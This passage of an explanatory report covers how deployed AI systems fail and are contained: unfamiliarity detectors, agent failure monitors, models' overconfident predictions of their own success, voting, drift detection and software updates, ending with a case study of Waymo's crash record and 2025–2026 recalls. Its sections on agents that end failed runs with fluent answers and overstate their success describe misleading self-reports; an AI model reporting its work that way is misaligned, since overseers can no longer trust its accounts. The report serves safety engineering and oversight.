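The rule limits harm only if somebody notices failures quickly. If the agent performs 1,000 tasks a day, fails once in 1,000 tasks, and clients take five days to find a wrong total, it will cause about five more failures before anyone hears of the first. Starting at 100 tasks a day would reduce that average to 0.5. The daily volume therefore matters as well as the size of the stage.

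### Why most alarms are false

A system still encounters unfamiliar inputs during a restricted release, so developers often add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score is high. The system can then abstain (decline to act) or hand the case to a person.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. The usefulness of its alarms depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

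| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 5,900 | 16% |
| 1 in 3 | 35,000 | 90% |

In the first row, the 95 correct alarms are hard to find among 4,995 false ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 familiar inputs. The last row resembles a citywide power cut. Nearly all the alarms are correct, but there are seven times as many as in the first row, and the people who answer them may not keep up.

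### How well detectors work

Many detectors measure how far an input's features, the numbers a network calculates on the way to its answer, are from those of its training examples. Many others use the network's uncertainty about its answer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither signal measures unfamiliarity. Training a network only to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to represent what makes an aeroplane different from both, so it may confidently call an aeroplane a cat. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A standard distance-based detector rated a dog as less familiar than an image from the trained categories 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

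Detectors also struggle to separate harmless changes from important ones. A taxi should usually keep going when a familiar street looks different in low sun, but not when an unknown object lies in the road. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared 17 versions of detectors on images of familiar kinds of object with an altered appearance. They scored between 50% and 80% by the same measure, and the two best were the paper's own. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector depends on which data count as familiar, so a published ranking is a poor basis for choosing one.

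Some changes don't show up in any single input. A delayed sensor reading, for example, can look normal even though its timing is wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors against nine kinds of disturbance in a simulated spacecraft landing. Several detected altered sensor readings well, but delayed readings and changes in how the craft responded to its controls were much harder to detect.

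*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that reads the internal state of a robot's model and predicts whether the current attempt will fail. Detectors were compared by F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real robot arm run by the model π0, in scenes with new objects, clutter and different lighting, an existing detector scored 0.41. An alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the attempts failed. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold raised its score to 0.54, still below the constant alarm. With another model, π0-FAST, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the constant alarm's 0.77. These scores are averages over nine thresholds, so one well-chosen threshold might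 do better, but choosing it requires examples that resemble the conditions of use.

Agents can also fail silently, ending a run with a fluent answer and no error message. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared each run's internal activity with that of 64 successful customer-service runs. Their detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 79% of the time. Counting steps alone achieved 72%, and a language model judge did no better than chance. On a smaller set of failures that also had no tool errors, the detector's figure fell to 62%.

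At a threshold that flags 10% of good runs, the detector catches 63% of failures. If 5% of runs fail, about a quarter of its alarms are correct, and if 1% fail, only 6% are. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such scores to decide which runs people review first. At a 1% failure rate, reviewing the flagged runs would find 63% of the failures, while reviewing the same number of runs at random would find about 11%. The detector would still miss the other 37%, so the absence of an alarm does not verify that a run succeeded.

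### Models' confidence in their own work

An agent could abstain when it expects to fail, but agents greatly overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then asked a second copy of each model how likely the finished work was to be correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
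|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A fixed correction could bring the averages down, but the predictions also barely separated good work from bad. The models gave successful work a higher probability than failed work only 51% to 58% of the time. Asking the second copy to look for bugs lowered its confidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell equally on good and bad work, so the change didn't help distinguish them. For the other two models, it fell more on bad work, though with 100 tasks these improvements could be due to chance.

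Those models date from 2025, but the problem has continued. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Every model lowered its predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than its success rate fell. A correction calculated from familiar work would therefore be too small for difficult work.

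*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence can help rank cases but is not a probability until someone recalibrates it against results. Ranking can still help an agent choose which tasks to hand to a person. Suppose an agent would fail at 10 of 100 tasks and hands 20 of the 100 to a person. If it picks the 20 at random, it will still fail at about 10% of the rest. If the 20 include half of the failures, the rate falls to 5 in 80, or about 6%.

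*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether language models decline to answer questions with missing information, false assumptions or no agreed answer. Larger models were no better at declining, and extra training in reasoning made models worse at it, although it improved their answers to other questions. Carefully written instructions helped somewhat.

### When stopping is dangerous

Abstention is useful only if doing nothing is safer than continuing. Swedish railways once used two separately written programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red and trains could wait. The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control its flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. The crew couldn't stop in mid-air, but they had backup procedures for landing without the system.

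A taxi falls between these cases because it can stop safely in a parking bay but not on a railway crossing. An agent can stop harmlessly before it moves a set of records, but stopping halfway may leave two incomplete ledgers.

False alarms make this worse. In the example with one unfamiliar input in 1,000, only 1.9% of alarms are correct. If each sudden stop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a collision, stopping at every alarm reduces collisions only if continuing through an unfamiliar situation would cause a collision more than about 5% of the time (0.001/0.019). A milder first response, such as slowing down or taking another reading, is often better.

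Handing over to a person also has drawbacks, because the person needs time to understand the situation and many systems may need help at once. Suppose each of 500 taxis requests help every five hours and each request takes two minutes. Four remote workers can handle that. If a power cut causes every taxi to request help every six minutes, the company needs 167 workers. It can't find that many in time, so each car needs a safe way to act without an answer. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design with three channels. One drives, a second checks its decisions, and a third takes over with a simpler safe behaviour when the check fails.

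### Checks, checkpoints and reversible actions

Containment limits the harm from errors that detection misses. In the three-state recovery model, checks raise the chance that a contaminated run becomes clean again, and reversible actions lower the chance that it fails.

Checking each step can improve reliability more than using a much better model. An agent that gets one edit in 1,000 wrong completes 500 edits correctly 61% of the time, but this rises to 95% if a check catches and corrects 90% of the wrong edits.

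The check has to use evidence that the agent didn't use. Wang and colleagues used a language model to assess which controls could have addressed the error in each of 95 failed runs. By this assessment, an independent judge reading the evidence the agent ignored could have addressed it in 74% of runs, written limits on the task in 67%, and a fresh look at the actual files or web pages in 43%. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

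A checkpoint is a saved state the system can return to. Suppose the same agent restarts from its last checkpoint whenever a perfect check finds an error. It makes about 825 edits on average before it succeeds if the only check comes at the end of the 500 edits, but about 526 if there is a check and a checkpoint every 50 edits. Checkpoints don't help if the agent would repeat the error, which Wang and colleagues thought likely in most of the runs they studied.

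Restoring an agent's files also doesn't undo what it has done elsewhere. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request an identifying code, so the bank can ignore a duplicate. A language model may word the second request differently, in which case a code calculated from the text won't match the first one. The surrounding software should create the code instead and store it where a restore won't reset it.

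Delaying an irreversible action is often the best protection. An agent can draft an email without sending it, move a file to a holding folder instead of deleting it, or schedule a payment for the next day. The delay should be longer than people usually take to notice a mistake.

### Voting and shared causes

Voting can correct an error without anyone knowing the right answer. If three voters err independently, each 1% of the time, at least two are wrong in only 0.03% of cases (3 × 0.01² × 0.99, plus a negligible chance that all three are). Suppose instead that 5% of each voter's errors come from a cause that affects all three. That cause alone makes the vote wrong in 0.05% of cases, and the total rises to about 0.08%. Using five voters would nearly eliminate the wrong votes caused by independent errors, but the 0.05% from the shared cause would remain.

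The 27-version experiment that Butler and Finelli cite tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

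The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when rounding matters. Joint failures also occurred across the two university groups, so studying at different universities did not prevent them.

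Knight and Leveson concluded that voting gives less reliability than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the tenfold excess may not apply to other software. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that these critics misdescribed it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

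Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. Replacing two models in a vote with more accurate ones therefore makes the vote more accurate, but the new models are more likely to make the same errors as each other when they are wrong.

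In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), so no method that picks one of the models' answers could score above 94.8%. A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted a joint failure rate of only 2.1%, so pairwise tests can badly underestimate joint failure. With 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a joint failure.

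A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Panels of models that grade other models' work have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. For a second vote, a check that works differently, such as adding up the ledger with ordinary software, is usually better than another language model.

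### A million steps without an error

Voting has nevertheless worked on one long task, the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting in a system called MAKER, which made all of the moves correctly.

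1. A separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, chooses each move. The call contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history.
2. The system discards any answer that is too long or has the wrong format.
3. It keeps asking for answers until one is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning move and the resulting position to the next call.

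Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that there is only one competing wrong answer. For every sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins by *k*, the mirror-image sequence makes the right answer win, and is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely. The chance that the vote is right is therefore

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle.

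| Error rate per vote | No voting (*k* = 1) | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 34% | 99% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, requiring a lead of one more vote makes an error about 1,000 times less likely, so the task can be about 1,000 times as long. The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

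The formula assumes that errors in repeated votes on the same move are independent, and the filter in step 2 helps make this roughly true. When an answer ran to more than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words), the model had often become confused, and the error rate rose from around 0.1% to around 10%. Without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than expected if errors were independent. Even with the filter, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

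The method suits the Tower of Hanoi because the puzzle can be split into separate steps. The current position contains all the information needed for the next call. Each move has one right answer in a fixed format, so the system can count identical votes. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry out a plan.

Few of the document-editing agent's tasks are like this. Two good answers to "write to the supplier about the missing invoice" will not match word for word, and the right category for a payment may depend on a contract the agent read 200 steps earlier. Voting also makes errors more likely on a step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If the model gets such a step right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers that to 23%, and the whole task can't succeed more often than that. Voting may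 still suit parts of a job, such as copying amounts from 10,000 receipts in a fixed layout.

### Watching for drift

After release, the conditions of use may change so slowly that no single input looks strange. Mittag and colleagues include a standard method for this, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance:

*g* today = max(0, *g* yesterday + *e* − ν − *k*),

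where *e* is today's measurement, ν is its normal value and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation.

Suppose clients normally correct 20 of an agent's tasks a day, and the developer sets *k* at 5 and the alarm threshold at 30. If corrections rise to 30 a day, *g* grows by about 5 a day and triggers the alarm in about six days. One bad day with 45 corrections raises *g* by only 20, and *g* falls again when corrections return to normal. CUSUM works best for lasting changes, so a separate alarm should cover sudden ones.

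What the developer measures matters more than the formula. Changes in the inputs are easy to track, but tracking them misses concept shift, where only the right response changes. Counting clients' corrections can mislead too, because the count also falls when clients stop checking. Only a regular audit of randomly chosen tasks avoids both problems. But if an audit of 300 tasks in a month finds no errors, the rule of three only puts that month's error rate at 1% or less, with 95% confidence. Such an audit would probably miss a rise from one error in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

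### How updates weaken earlier evidence

Developers usually respond to a failure by updating the software, but the reliability evidence gathered so far comes from the old version. Suppose an agent has completed a million tasks without a failure, so its failure rate is probably below 3 in a million. If an update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that makes one task in 1,000 fail, that risk alone adds an expected 10 failures per million tasks, more than three times the old limit.

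Evidence from before a change keeps some value if the developer has reason to think the change made the system no worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a new version of a car, or to the same car in a new environment. The assessor has to state what is already known about how the failure rate before the change relates to the rate after it.

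*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows that evidence from an old area may add little to confidence in a new one. In its example, an assessor begins 80% confident that a car is safe enough, and has good but not conclusive reasons to expect that the new area will be no harder than the old one. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new area, the assessor's confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it to about 89.9%. Further driving in the old area adds almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about how the two areas differ, and only evidence from the new area can resolve it.

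Frequent updates can therefore prevent a developer from ever gathering much evidence about any one version. If a developer releases a new version every 100,000 tasks and can't justify carrying evidence over from earlier versions, it can't show that any version's failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. Fewer, larger updates allow more time to gather evidence on each, but they leave known faults in place for longer. Operators such as Waymo, which change both their fleets' restrictions and their software during operation, face this choice constantly.

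An update needs its own staged release, though it can be faster than the first. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 inputs and have people examine only the cases where the outputs differ. Reviewing 50 such cases takes a day or two. This comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make in the same way. The new version can then handle 1% of real tasks, and the developer can switch back to the old one if failures reach the limit set in the stopping rule.

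A customer who rents a model from another company should find out whether that company can change it without notice. If it can, the customer's tests may have been run on a version that is no longer in use.

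## A case judged step by step: Waymo's driverless taxis in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has an unusually full public record. It publishes how many miles its taxis drive without a human driver, and US regulators publish reports of its crashes and recalls. An outsider can so work through most of the questions a developer should answer before release, and see whether good results in ordinary conditions carried over to unusual ones.

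### The crash record

According to Waymo's online safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a 94.8% reduction. Dividing 55 by 0.948 gives about 58 expected crashes, so Waymo's cars had about three. The other rows of this table use the same method.

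| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The interval in the first row covers the true averages that are consistent with three crashes. A fleet that averages 8.8 such crashes over this distance has a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, and a fleet that averages 0.6 has a 2.5% chance of three or more. Dividing these averages by 58 gives an interval of 1% to 15% of the human rate. This calculation assumes that the human rate is known exactly.

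Waymo relies on police reports to decide which crashes were serious, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. It has had so few serious crashes that three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it has too few miles to detect a difference. Even if no one had died in its 271 million miles, the total would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed.

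### How the human benchmark works

Waymo takes the human crash rate from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It then makes two adjustments that raise this rate.

The first adjustment is for location. People mostly hail taxis in dense areas, where crashes are more common, so Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the places where its cars drive most. According to release notes from Waymo (2025), this raised the benchmark by 18% to 29%, depending on the type of crash, in data up to July 2024.

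The second adjustment is for crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, and applies it only to the "any injury" row. Without this correction, human drivers would have about 700 expected injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74%. If the location adjustment were also removed, using the 2024 ratio, the reduction would still be about 66%.

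The benchmark is an average of all human drivers, so it can be used to estimate how Waymo's cars change the current number of crashes, but it is a lower standard than a competent driver. Waymo also has not adjusted for time of day, because the mileage data give only yearly averages.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, made its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of driverless companies' crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's rate of such crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas and years.

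Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers would be expected to have about 200 over the same distance, and random variation in Waymo's count gives an interval of roughly 59% to 75% for the reduction. The researchers' judgements add some uncertainty, but even if they had missed half of the reportable crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 36% lower. The comparison is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. Companies don't have to publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors.

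Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small because Waymo only began limited service there in 2024, the last year of the study. For example, if its cars had four crashes where human drivers would have had 3.85, the true rate could be anywhere from 72% lower than the human rate to 2.7 times as high.

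By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than would be expected of human drivers. It also reports no serious-injury crashes there, but human drivers would have been expected to have only about 3.6, so that result alone is weak evidence. The early IIHS figure shows how little a developer can know about a new city in its first months, but it is no reason to think that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers in Austin.

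The benefit also varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had 404. In rear-end crashes, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Teoh and colleagues' results help explain the difference. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often.

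### What the comparison leaves out

The human benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, but does not say whether the 271.3 million miles include them. Including them would hardly affect the average. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways, leaving them out would lower the expected number of serious crashes from 58 to 52 and the reduction from 95% to 94%. But the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways.

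The totals also combine every version of the software, so a fault that lasted two months would barely affect them. They cover five areas, but Waymo was operating in at least 13 by November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

### School buses

Reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describe failures in much more specific conditions. When Waymo recalls its cars, it usually updates their software or limits where they may drive. All five recalls below concern situations that make up a small share of driving.

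| Recall | Situation | What the cars could do |
|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | A stopped school bus | Drive on before the bus was ready |
| 26E026, May 2026 | A flooded road with a higher speed limit | Slow down but not stop |
| 26E035, July 2026 | Freeway construction | Enter the construction zone at speed |
| 26E086, November 2026 | A closed freeway lane | Enter the lane and keep driving |
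| A second recall in November 2026 | An officer directing traffic | Drive on too early |

In the United States, drivers must usually stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces Waymo's problem to an interaction between two parts of its software. One part, which had worked for some time, kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed another part, which predicts what other road users will do. After the change, some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

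Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first event it knows of happened on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knows of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, while Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

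Evidence from earlier versions could not have ruled out this fault, because those versions did not have it. Waymo could have looked for it by running the old and new software on the same simulated encounters with school buses. Each simulation would have needed to run until the bus drove away, because a car that stops and then leaves too early behaves correctly at first.

Austin school officials reported at least five more violations after the fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, and that most of the known violations had happened after the fix.

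These counts don't show whether the fix lowered the rate of violations, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and a year had passed since. If there had been 20 violations before the fix and 30 afterwards, but the cars had met five times as many stopped school buses in the later period, the rate would have fallen by 70%. Regulators need the number of encounters to tell whether the rate fell. The later violations show that the fix did not remove every cause.

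### Floods and hand signals

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from such roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

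The car's detector had worked, so a better one would not have helped. Slowing down wasn't enough, because water can make a car lose control even at reduced speed. After a single event, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive. This limits the harm without an estimate of how often such events would happen, but it depends on predicting where floods will occur.

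The recall over hand signals followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the general fault as failing to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

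As in the school bus failure, the car stopped correctly and then moved too soon. A tester could look for such failures by hiding the officer for a few seconds, or keeping the bus stopped for an unusually long time, and checking whether the car still waits.

### The San Francisco power cut

In the power cut of December 2025, some cars blocked traffic while they waited for replies to their confirmation requests. Waymo's crash comparison includes any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped taxi, but it doesn't measure the harm from blocked traffic, such as delays to ambulances. Doubling the fleet would also roughly double the number of requests in the next power cut, even if each car sent them no more often.

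Before expanding, Waymo could have simulated its whole fleet with a third of the city's traffic signals out and measured how long each request took to answer.

### The freeway sequence

The record of freeway closures is the most useful for judging a fix, because Waymo changed its system, returned to freeways and then had a similar problem again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates up to June, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Rivers, Claims Journal and Paoletto, 2026) gives the later ones.

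| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp closure signs and enters a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
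| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | Waymo begins a software update |
| 25 June | Its cars begin to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight further events in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo stops freeway driving in every state |
| 19 November | Waymo files the recalls on closed lanes and hand signals |

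The 13 events in April and May happened on only three days. When several cars running the same software reach the same closure, their failures share a cause, so the 13 events may provide little more information than three would.

Waymo's April measures addressed cars that drove past closure signs on ramps. In May, in another region, cars entered closed lanes from the lane beside them. According to NHTSA's report, the software in the May events failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. Testing only closed ramps would have missed the second cause. To find it, a tester would have had to combine a line of cones with another danger, such as debris in the car's own lane, and vary the layout of both.

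The broader June update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Slowing down offers little protection when the car doesn't recognise the zone. The remote staff and the information on planned closures relied less on that recognition, although the information can't help with a closure that is missing from the records.

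NHTSA's report lists these changes without test results, so an outsider can't tell how much evidence Waymo had when it returned to freeways. The following months could have provided some evidence, but measuring it requires the number of closures the cars met, which Waymo has not published. Suppose they met 20 closed lanes a day and nothing went wrong in the 98 days from 25 June to the end of September. That would be 1,960 encounters, and the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about one in 650. If each day's 20 encounters were all at one closure and the cars always behaved alike, there would be only 98 independent trials, and the limit would be about one closure in 33.

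A quiet summer would therefore not have ruled out more failures in the autumn. The June update may still have helped, even though Waymo had 11 events from 1 October to 9 November. It had 13 in a similar length of time in the spring. If its cars met three times as many closures in the autumn, the rate per closure fell by 72%, but if they met the same number, it fell by only 15%. With the update, Waymo had shown that it could respond to the faults it knew about, but there was no public evidence of how often its cars would still enter a closed lane.

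Waymo could have prevented some of these events by using a stricter stopping rule. Pausing freeway driving after the event on 11 April would have prevented the five on 19 April, and pausing after the first event in October would have prevented up to ten more. A pause has drawbacks, so a company could reasonably allow more failures before pausing if they were minor. Neither Waymo nor the regulators reported collisions or injuries in the autumn events, but these events are hard to call minor because a car at speed among road workers can kill someone.

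### California's ban and the position at the end of November

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto reports that the department cited three cars in a construction closure on Highway 101, apparently the events of 9 November, and a car that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The department also noted that cars had kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's corrective measures. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state in 2026.

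The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*. This protects road workers, but it also stops Waymo from collecting evidence from driverless cars on the freeways where many of the failures happened, so the company will have to rely more on evidence from simulations, closed tracks and other places.

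As of 30 November 2026, Waymo had no final remedy for how its cars handled closed freeway lanes. The recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars, and the only protection in place was keeping them off freeways. NHTSA had only recently begun examining the school-bus fix. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board were also investigating a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

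### A large benefit and recurring failures

The case for Waymo's cars rests on estimates of how many injuries they prevent. Earlier in 2026, when its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The newer totals give nearly the same rate: 55 fewer such crashes in 271 million miles, or about 0.8 a week at that weekly mileage. If human drivers took over all those miles, stopping the service for ten weeks could lead to about eight more serious-injury crashes.

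Waymo's average would look good even if its 24 known entries into freeway closures had been very dangerous. Suppose each entry had a 10% chance of causing a serious crash. The 24 entries would then add 2.4 expected crashes to the three that Waymo had, and the overall reduction would fall only from 95% to 91%. Road workers and passengers would suffer most of the additional injuries, while the people who benefit from safer driving on city streets would hardly notice a difference.

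Deciding separately for each set of conditions avoids having to choose between the two readings. The evidence strongly supports continuing on surface streets in the areas where Waymo has driven tens of millions of miles, but it does not support freeway driving until Waymo can show that its cars handle closures safely. Taking the cars off freeways gives up little of the benefit Waymo has measured, because that benefit is on surface streets.

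To return to freeways, Waymo would need evidence that matches the size of its fleet. Suppose its cars meet 30 different closures a night. After 300 independent closures without an error, the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean a car driving into a closure about every three nights. After 3,000, it could still mean about one a month. To show that this would happen no more than once a year, Waymo would need about 33,000 closures without an error. Its cars would take three years to meet that many on real roads, so Waymo would have to combine driving with realistic simulation, or keep its cars off any freeway with a planned closure and prepare for the closures it doesn't know about.
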